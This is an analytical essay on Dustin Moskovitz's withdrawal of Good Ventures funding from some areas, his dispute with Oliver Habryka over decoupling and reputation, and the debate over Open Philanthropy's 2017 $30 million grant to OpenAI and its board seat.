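### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz asked people to quote him instead of paraphrasing him after one of his remarks backfired. Habryka had guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna had strong opinions about anything that hurt their public reputation or was "weird" in a way that might impose other costs on them. Moskovitz at first said this was basically right, but he withdrew the remark when readers took it as an admission that he was worried about public relations. He explained that he had been pleased to see the part about other costs and had meant to agree with that.

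Moskovitz wrote that "PR risk" was "an unnecessarily narrow mental frame". He was also running short of "energy, attention, stress, political influence", which he considered "more finite than capital". He was willing to bear some of these burdens for work he believed in, such as his and Tuna's involvement in national politics, which made him anxious about retribution. He lacked that conviction about insect welfare, and the number of small areas like it kept growing. He said he had failed to foresee this while Good Ventures was expanding. When he cut back, he looked for areas where he had low conviction and saw the most potential for pain.

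Moskovitz also felt responsible for what grantees did with the money, "reputationally or otherwise". He did not want to wake up to find that someone he loathed had been given a platform, "only to discover I paid for the platform". One commenter guessed that he meant Richard Hanania, a controversial writer who had spoken at Manifest, and objected that Manifest was hardly more of a rationalist event than an effective altruist one. Moskovitz replied that rationalists were "the force that actively makes room for it", even at other people's events, because of their norm of decoupling.

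Decoupling means judging a claim or a person's work separately from the person's other opinions or associations. Someone who decouples will read a good statistics paper by an author whose politics they find repellent, and may invite the author to speak about statistics. Moskovitz thought this had turned into a kind of purity test, in which rationalists welcomed people with fringe opinions so long as they held at least one view that was both true and contrarian. If rationalists wanted money they could use as they chose, he wrote, they should find donors who sincerely shared the ideal of decoupling.

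Habryka thought this misdescribed the community. He replied that rationalists do not dismiss everything a person says because of one shocking opinion, but are very selective about whom they respect. He had found many people on LessWrong despicable, and thought that anyone who runs a forum must let users judge such people for themselves. He also denied wanting complete freedom to act as he chose.

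They disagreed partly about what a grant means. Habryka wanted Moskovitz to decouple too, by funding Lightcone's work on AI safety without endorsing everyone who gathered around it. Moskovitz saw paying for a venue as itself a form of participation. One can accept decoupling as a rule for weighing arguments and still think it gives a donor no reason to fund the venue.

Readers of the podcast discussion disagreed about how much of the dispute was about reputation. One commenter on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* thought that Habryka's version left out a lot, mostly in ways that made Moskovitz look bad. The commenter tentatively suggested that Moskovitz felt morally responsible for grants he might regret, found it draining to answer for work he had no time to examine, and hoped that new donors would share the burden. Another reader doubted that these motives differed much from concern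 for reputation, arguing that a good reputation provides political influence and freedom from arguments.

There is a difference, but staff still have to guess. Program officers can more easily estimate whether a newspaper will attack a project than know whom Moskovitz loathes or how much conviction he has about insects. Moskovitz also chose to explain less. He told the forum that people used any additional information as "attack surface", and later clarified that he meant attacks from effective altruists, whose attitude he summed up as "give an inch, fight a mile". He had reason to feel this way, having spent hours answering strangers' questions about his own money. But in the worked example, the 6 projects he would have approved are lost only because staff do not know his limits, so the less he explains, the larger that number is likely to be.

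### Whether controversial work attracts or repels support

Moskovitz said he belonged to the "less is less" school of public relations, meaning that people would attack Good Ventures less if it did fewer controversial things. Habryka replied that people would also praise and help it less, since he credited strange ideas with attracting Tallinn, Buterin and McCaleb. He had in mind work on decision theory, wild animal suffering, and copying human minds into computers.

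Tallinn became interested in AI risk around 2009 through Yudkowsky's writing, well before Open Philanthropy existed. Unusual ideas attracted him, as Habryka says, but Open Philanthropy's grants cannot have caused his initial interest, which is roughly what Moskovitz objected.

McCaleb's case is more favourable to Habryka. The Navigation Fund, which gives away McCaleb's money, took over several animal projects Good Ventures had dropped. According to a reply under Tremlett's post, 80 to 90 percent of the Shrimp Welfare Project's funding had come from Open Philanthropy, and the Navigation Fund planned to fill the gap until at least the end of 2026. It did the same for Wild Animal Initiative. So at least one large donor was not put off by work on shrimp. This also fits Moskovitz's stated wish for somebody who felt strongly about such causes to "take the wheel". But the Arthropoda Foundation,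 formed to support scientists whose research on insect sentience Open Philanthropy had funded, had not replaced all of the lost money by November 2024.

The abandoned areas had probably not done much harm to anyone's reputation. One commenter observed that nearly all the hostile press of the previous year had been about FTX, billionaire philanthropy and the risk of human extinction from AI, and that Good Ventures was staying in AI safety. Nobody in the discussion cited a damaging article about shrimp or wild animals. Another commenter replied that the harm could still come, since it would be easy to write a hostile story about rich people in Silicon Valley spending millions on the welfare of robots that do not exist yet. This commenter's well-educated friends already found research on digital minds a strange use of money.

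Akash called the result of avoiding controversy "lose-lose", because many people in policy and journalism thought poorly of Open Philanthropy anyway, in some cases because it seemed secretive and indirect. But nobody knows how much worse the coverage might have been if it had been less cautious.

Moskovitz was a very large donor who had supported the rationalists for years, and his best evidence was that they had put him off. He suggested that Habryka learn from the episode how attractive his ideas were to people he might need, instead of concluding that "it is the constituents who are wrong". Habryka later agreed that his failure to win Moskovitz over was "crucial evidence". In purely financial terms, losing a donor of this size could outweigh gaining several smaller ones.

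Donors who gave are easier to identify than people who stayed away because the movement seemed too odd, so any count of known supporters will tend to favour Habryka's argument. His examples show that controversial work can attract large donations, but not that it attracts more money than it drives away.

### Whether a donor can hand over responsibility

If Moskovitz's difficulty was having to answer for every grant, he could in principle let someone else choose them. A commenter proposed that Good Ventures give a large lump sum to a legally independent organisation, which would choose its own grants. Good Ventures could then tell critics of those grants that it had no control over them.

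Moskovitz had once suggested this himself, and his team had told him, "quite correctly" in his view, that it was naive to expect critics to accept the excuse. His example was Chesa Boudin, a controversial former district attorney of San Francisco. In 2019 Good Ventures made a grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported Boudin. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin and did not vote in the election that recalled him. Many people in the city still held Moskovitz responsible for Boudin, and a public statement setting out the facts helped only a little.

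The example shows that donors can be blamed for distant uses of their money. An endowment might attract less blame, since an independent body would choose the recipients, whereas Good Ventures had chosen this one itself. Habryka, though, agreed with Moskovitz about the likely effect on his reputation. He added that donors damage trust when they route money through other organisations to hide their connection to a project. He still favoured an endowment, even if Moskovitz's reputation suffered, because it would create a funder that did not depend on Moskovitz's continued approval. Moskovitz said he might return to the idea in some years if it proved impossible to bring in enough other donors.

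Habryka also thought Moskovitz was overestimating how much he had to defend. He argued that billionaires spend fortunes on yachts without explaining themselves, so Moskovitz could give money to things he thought were good without explaining himself either. The comparison is not very convincing, because grant recipients may hold conferences or campaign for a district attorney, and people are more likely to read a donor's values into that work than into a yacht.

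An endowment would do even less to ease Moskovitz's conscience than to protect his reputation. If he objects to having paid for a platform, it hardly matters which intermediary chose the speakers. On the question of responsibility, Habryka argued that a donor cannot escape it by withdrawing. "Acts by omission are real acts", he wrote. He thought that a funder who gives heavily to a growing movement but neglects the places where its members argue and correct one another shares the blame for what goes wrong. He compared such a funder to a manager who hires too many people and ignores how they settle in.

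Moskovitz had complained that people blamed him even for what he did not do, and Habryka's argument would make that blame partly fair. But Moskovitz could not use it to decide which projects to support, because every donor leaves nearly everything unfunded. Moskovitz did not claim that withdrawing was best for the world. He wrote that he had long accepted that he would not live up to Habryka's values and was "only trying to get back into integrity with my own".

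He also said that he wanted "agency over our grants", which an endowment would have taken away and Lightcone Commons does not.

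## The 2017 OpenAI grant and the strategy behind it

In March 2017, when Moskovitz and Tuna still deferred to Open Philanthropy's staff, the staff recommended giving OpenAI $30 million in equal parts over three years. OpenAI was then a young nonprofit that worked mostly on advancing AI research. Under the agreement, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee its work on safety and governance. Habryka objects less to the $30 million than to the strategy it served. He calls it the "inside game", meaning trying to make AI companies safer by working in them, funding them or sitting on their boards.

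### What Open Philanthropy wanted from the grant

Open Philanthropy (2017) said openly that it was paying for influence. It thought general support for OpenAI would probably do some good, but its main reason for the grant was the partnership. Its staff reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, a leading AI research organisation would probably have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on reducing risk. They thought OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted that description, and that close involvement with one of them would let Open Philanthropy encourage safety research there, make such research more respectable elsewhere and learn how the field worked. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend) and for analysis of future policy problems.

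OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy's staff responded by proposing general support and a partnership. A grant restricted to safety research was therefore a realistic alternative, though it would have given Open Philanthropy less influence.

The same page disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. A forum commenter contrasted this with Open Philanthropy's review of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which took a mathematical approach to AI safety. All four technical advisers on that review came from machine learning or favoured approaches based on it, so they were inclined to doubt MIRI's methods. The commenter could find no equivalent sceptics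 involved in the OpenAI grant. Open Philanthropy talked to other safety organisations and AI labs before deciding, but it did not say what they had advised.

### What became of the board seat

Karnofsky left the board in 2021. He had a conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had left OpenAI and helped start a rival company, Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined the board the same year, and outsiders have guessed that Karnofsky recommended her. He later described the seat as Open Philanthropy's "for a few years", so the grant had not, strictly, bought Toner's place.

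On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors, including Toner, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Toner then left the board. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had joined the effort to remove Altman partly because he feared what advanced AI could do in the wrong hands, later left the company. According to VICE's *OpenAI Co-Founder Wanted a Doomsday Bunker in Case AGI Caused the Rapture*, Altman came out of the episode "probably more powerful than before". In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors.

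One LessWrong commenter thought the grant had been reasonable and that the mistake was losing the board seats. By the commenter's count, people concerned with AI safety made up about half the board at the start of 2023 and none of it a year later. The commenter was surprised that nobody seemed to have fought harder to keep them on it.

Open Philanthropy had planned to review the grant informally every year and more deeply after three years, when it would assess whether OpenAI was "a significant positive force" for reducing the risks of AI. A forum reader looked for a published review and for later grants to OpenAI, and found neither. The reader speculated from the lack of further grants that Open Philanthropy had not found OpenAI to be such a force. Another explanation is that OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 and could then raise far larger sums from investors, so a further donation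 would have achieved much less.

### Habryka's case against the inside game

In May 2024, as several of OpenAI's leading safety researchers were leaving, Stephen Fowler started a discussion about the grant on LessWrong. He argued that OpenAI was neglecting safety and that this had always been the likely outcome, because people seldom turn down great wealth and power. He concluded that "anyone and everyone" involved in recommending the grant should have no further role in AI safety decisions, and named Karnofsky and Christiano. He also suggested that "objective third parties" should re-examine their other decisions, but later withdrew this, saying that people who had predicted the problem would be better placed to do it.

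Habryka appears to be the commenter who offered to defend roughly this position in a public debate, though he said he did not agree with all of it. In the commenter's version, the inside game at AI labs was "really bad, failed in predictable ways" and had "deeply eroded trust in community leadership". The commenter blamed the loss of trust on the strategy's adversarial dynamics and said that many, though not all, of the people involved "should be let go". This is a narrower conclusion than Fowler's.

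When someone asked whether there should be predictions on record if the failure was predictable, the same commenter replied that he had publicly opposed the strategy since 2018. He said he had expected the labs' incentives to defeat it and conflicts of interest to do a lot of damage outside the labs. He offered no old comments, though he said he could dig them up, and relied on people at the labs to remember his opposition. If the date is right, he began opposing the strategy publicly a year after the grant, so his opposition is poor evidence that he foresaw the grant's failure. It is better evidence that he foresaw problems with the strategy, which people concerned with AI safety kept pursuing at OpenAI and later at Anthropic.

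Habryka raised a similar concern about Anthropic in his message explaining why Lightcone was closing its shared offices in 2023. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* quotes him as "quite worried" about the company's plan for alignment, which he thought amounted to earning a seat at the table by building powerful AI.

In 2017, the blogger Ben Hoffman warned in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that OpenAI presented ordinary AI research as a route to safe superintelligence, and so drew attention and money away from groups such as MIRI that worked on the problem directly. He also argued that Open Philanthropy gave up more than money for its seat on OpenAI's board. Its $30 million grant was only 3 percent of the $1 billion that OpenAI was supposed to receive from its backers. Hoffman reasoned that if OpenAI hardly needed the money, it must have wanted Open Philanthropy's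 endorsement.

Hoffman's percentage probably understates how much the money mattered. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its expenses, so it spent about $32 million in total. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year would have covered nearly a third of that. This weakens his inference that OpenAI mainly wanted an endorsement, but it strengthens Fowler's separate worry that the grant sped up OpenAI's research.

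### Whether the bet was sound when Open Philanthropy made it

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research answered Fowler by quoting the grant page's statement that the benefits would come from the partnership. He argued that anyone condemning the people behind the grant had to show that it was an obvious mistake at the time, not just that OpenAI was bad. He pointed out that when the board dismissed Altman, prediction markets showed a real chance that he would stay out. If Altman had stayed out, critics would hardly have called the grant's effect on governance underwhelming.

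Fowler replied that Open Philanthropy knew OpenAI much better than the people betting on the outcome did. The markets also show only that the result was uncertain in November 2023, not that the staff had good reason in 2017 to expect a board seat to work. The way the dismissal failed fits the argument about incentives fairly well, because the directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but employees and investors with a lot to lose took his side.

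Another participant thought the venture had probably done more harm than good, but still considered it a great idea in advance. These views are consistent, because a bet with a one-in-five chance of returning ten times its cost is worth making even though it will usually lose. The calculation changes if losing does harm beyond the money staked, and this is Habryka's strongest point against the grant's defenders. He thinks the inside game also led followers to lose trust in the community's leaders, and a funder that counted only the $30 million would have underestimated the risk.

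Habryka's call for dismissals is in tension with another of his complaints. One commenter in the thread warned that leaders who lose their jobs over visible failures will stop making bold bets, because few people notice the good opportunities they pass up. Habryka describes the same problem among program officers who held back doubtful grants after Moskovitz became more selective. If Open Philanthropy had dismissed staff because a bold grant went wrong, the remaining officers would have had another reason to be cautious. Another commenter suggested judging leaders by how they had treated people who disagreed with them, which would at least spare those who took a risk openly and listened to objections. Habryka's charge that the strategy was adversarial might count against its leaders on that test, but he gave no examples in the thread.

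### What the grant changed

People often confuse objections to OpenAI's existence with objections to the grant. Yudkowsky has called the founding of OpenAI a disaster for cooperation between AI developers, a claim that can be assessed by imagining a world without OpenAI. But OpenAI was founded in 2015, two years before the grant, so assessing the grant requires imagining that OpenAI existed without the $30 million and without Karnofsky ever joining its board.

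Moskovitz appears to be the anonymous forum commenter who went back through correspondence from the time and talked to Karnofsky about it. The commenter thought it effectively certain that OpenAI would have started without the grant. He recalled Altman's attitude as an invitation to join in, with "no worries if not". Without the grant, he thought, OpenAI would probably have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit arm before 2019, or its first donors would have given more. On this account, the grant may have delayed the for-profit arm.

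A critic replied that OpenAI might have run out of money before it produced anything impressive enough to attract Microsoft's $1 billion. The critic compared its research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of winning. A $30 million grant would then give a 26 percent chance of at least one win. But the grant's effect depends on how many draws OpenAI could already afford. If it had money for 100, another 30 would raise its chance from about 63 to 73 percent, and if it had money for 1,000, they would add almost nothing.

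Moskovitz called this a bad analogy. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI lab, and had seen investors put in money because they liked the story and the smaller results along the way. He argued that if money ran low, OpenAI could have raised a modest sum at a lower valuation, without first having to justify $1 billion. He makes a good case that the grant did not save OpenAI, but a less convincing one that it made no difference to OpenAI's speed, since he allows that OpenAI might otherwise have had a smaller budget.

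The grant may have had a larger effect, for better or worse, by encouraging people to work at OpenAI than through its money, even if it persuaded only a small share of those who went. Fowler thought the relationship had led people to take jobs there. One defender of the grant guessed that effective altruists and others worried about the long-term future had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years by working at OpenAI. The defender thought that the grant had not brought most of them there, and that their presence had probably done good on balance, through safety research and influence.

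All this has to be weighed against whatever Karnofsky achieved. A supporter argued that the grant would be an excellent trade if it made the AI race 0.001 percent faster and OpenAI 5 percent more focused on alignment. A sceptic, who was very unsure, replied that a speed-up of 0.1 percent might be enough to make it a bad trade. The supporter thought the real speed-up was well above 0.001 percent. Nobody has measured the speed-up or the change in OpenAI's focus, so these numbers are guesses, and the answer depends heavily on them.

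When OpenAI promised in 2023 to spend 20 percent of its computing power on alignment over four years, one forum reader saw this as a sign that the grant had paid off. Another pointed out that the promise covered only computing power OpenAI had already secured, which would be a tiny share of what it used by 2027. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the work in May 2024. Karnofsky had left the board two years before the promise, and no public evidence connects him with it.

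An episode from 2022 counts against the partnership. When someone suggested that OpenAI might use agreements that stop former employees from criticising it, Karnofsky replied that he did not know whether it did and had not signed one himself. One of Fowler's readers thought Karnofsky should have asked his contacts at OpenAI, or the effective altruist then on its board.

Moskovitz said that Karnofsky had spoken up for "safety and governance concerns" and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. He was unsure what else he could legally share, and added that it is hard to establish what any one director changes. Karnofsky told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that faster AI progress is bad, all else being equal. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than the company that would have taken its place. He called the question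 "highly debatable". OpenAI has not published the minutes of its board meetings, which would show what Karnofsky argued for and whether it changed any decisions, but not what OpenAI would have done with a different director.

### Habryka's verdict on Open Philanthropy as a whole

Habryka's criticism goes well beyond one grant. When he corrected the podcast listener who had blamed only Good Ventures, he said the net effect of everything Open Philanthropy did was bad. He still thought so after allowing for Good Ventures' restrictions, though he was then "much less confident". He based this judgement partly on how Open Philanthropy had handled those restrictions.

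In 2024 Habryka praised Open Philanthropy's work on reducing lead exposure as good and neglected, and he suspected that political caution distorted its global health work less than its AI work. But he also said that he cared vastly less about the lead programme than about Open Philanthropy's effect on AI safety and the rationalist community. Someone who shared all his complaints about the inside game but cared more about global health could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about Open Philanthropy's overall effect. Habryka has not published a tally of benefits and harms that would let others check his conclusion.

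Although Karnofsky proposed to take the OpenAI seat himself, Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy "would probably be good for the world" if Karnofsky still led it. Habryka had many disagreements with him but had been impressed by his judgement on many issues where he thought Open Philanthropy later went wrong. The OpenAI grant therefore can't be the main reason for Habryka's verdict on Open Philanthropy, or he would think worse of the person most responsible for it. A reader who had gone through about four years of grants had a similar impression, finding that almost all the ones that might help with superintelligence came before Karnofsky left.

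In 2026 Habryka went further and said that the lab strategy and the 2024 exits were "highly related". He traced both mostly to "power-seeking strategies" that people adopt out of naive consequentialism. Naive consequentialists judge a plan by the results they expect and give too little weight to the harm done by dishonesty or broken trust. Habryka did not think this tendency was unique to Open Philanthropy. He said that some of its staff resisted it better than most effective altruists, and credited Karnofsky with helping to build that resistance. He also said he had predicted something like Moskovitz's withdrawal without knowing Moskovitz's views, mainly by watching how Anthropic's position in the community was changing.

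The person Habryka was arguing with thought these were separate attitudes that could have different causes. Karnofsky and a group of researchers had worked out Open Philanthropy's approach to AI years earlier, and some of them had found MIRI's way of reasoning off-putting, while Moskovitz saw rationalists as a risk to his reputation. The same person argued that an organisation can change a great deal when its senior people leave. Habryka answered that a successor's beliefs are often a better guide to the surrounding community than a founder's.

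The two decisions may plausibly be linked. An organisation that wants influence may seek out powerful allies and drop embarrassing ones, and Moskovitz listed political influence among the things he was running short of. But he also said he was tired of answering for other people's work, which is a reason to withdraw from public fights rather than to seek power. Different people made the two decisions, and in 2017 the staff took on a controversial partner because they thought the partnership was worth it.

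Habryka's theory is also hard to test against some of the evidence, because he can attribute both silence and open criticism to the pursuit of influence. In 2024 he thought that grantees could safely criticise OpenAI but ran a slight risk if they criticised Anthropic. His explanation, which may be true, was that Open Philanthropy had no goodwill left to protect at OpenAI after the attempt to remove Altman. His claim to have predicted the 2024 exits would be stronger support if he could produce a dated prediction.
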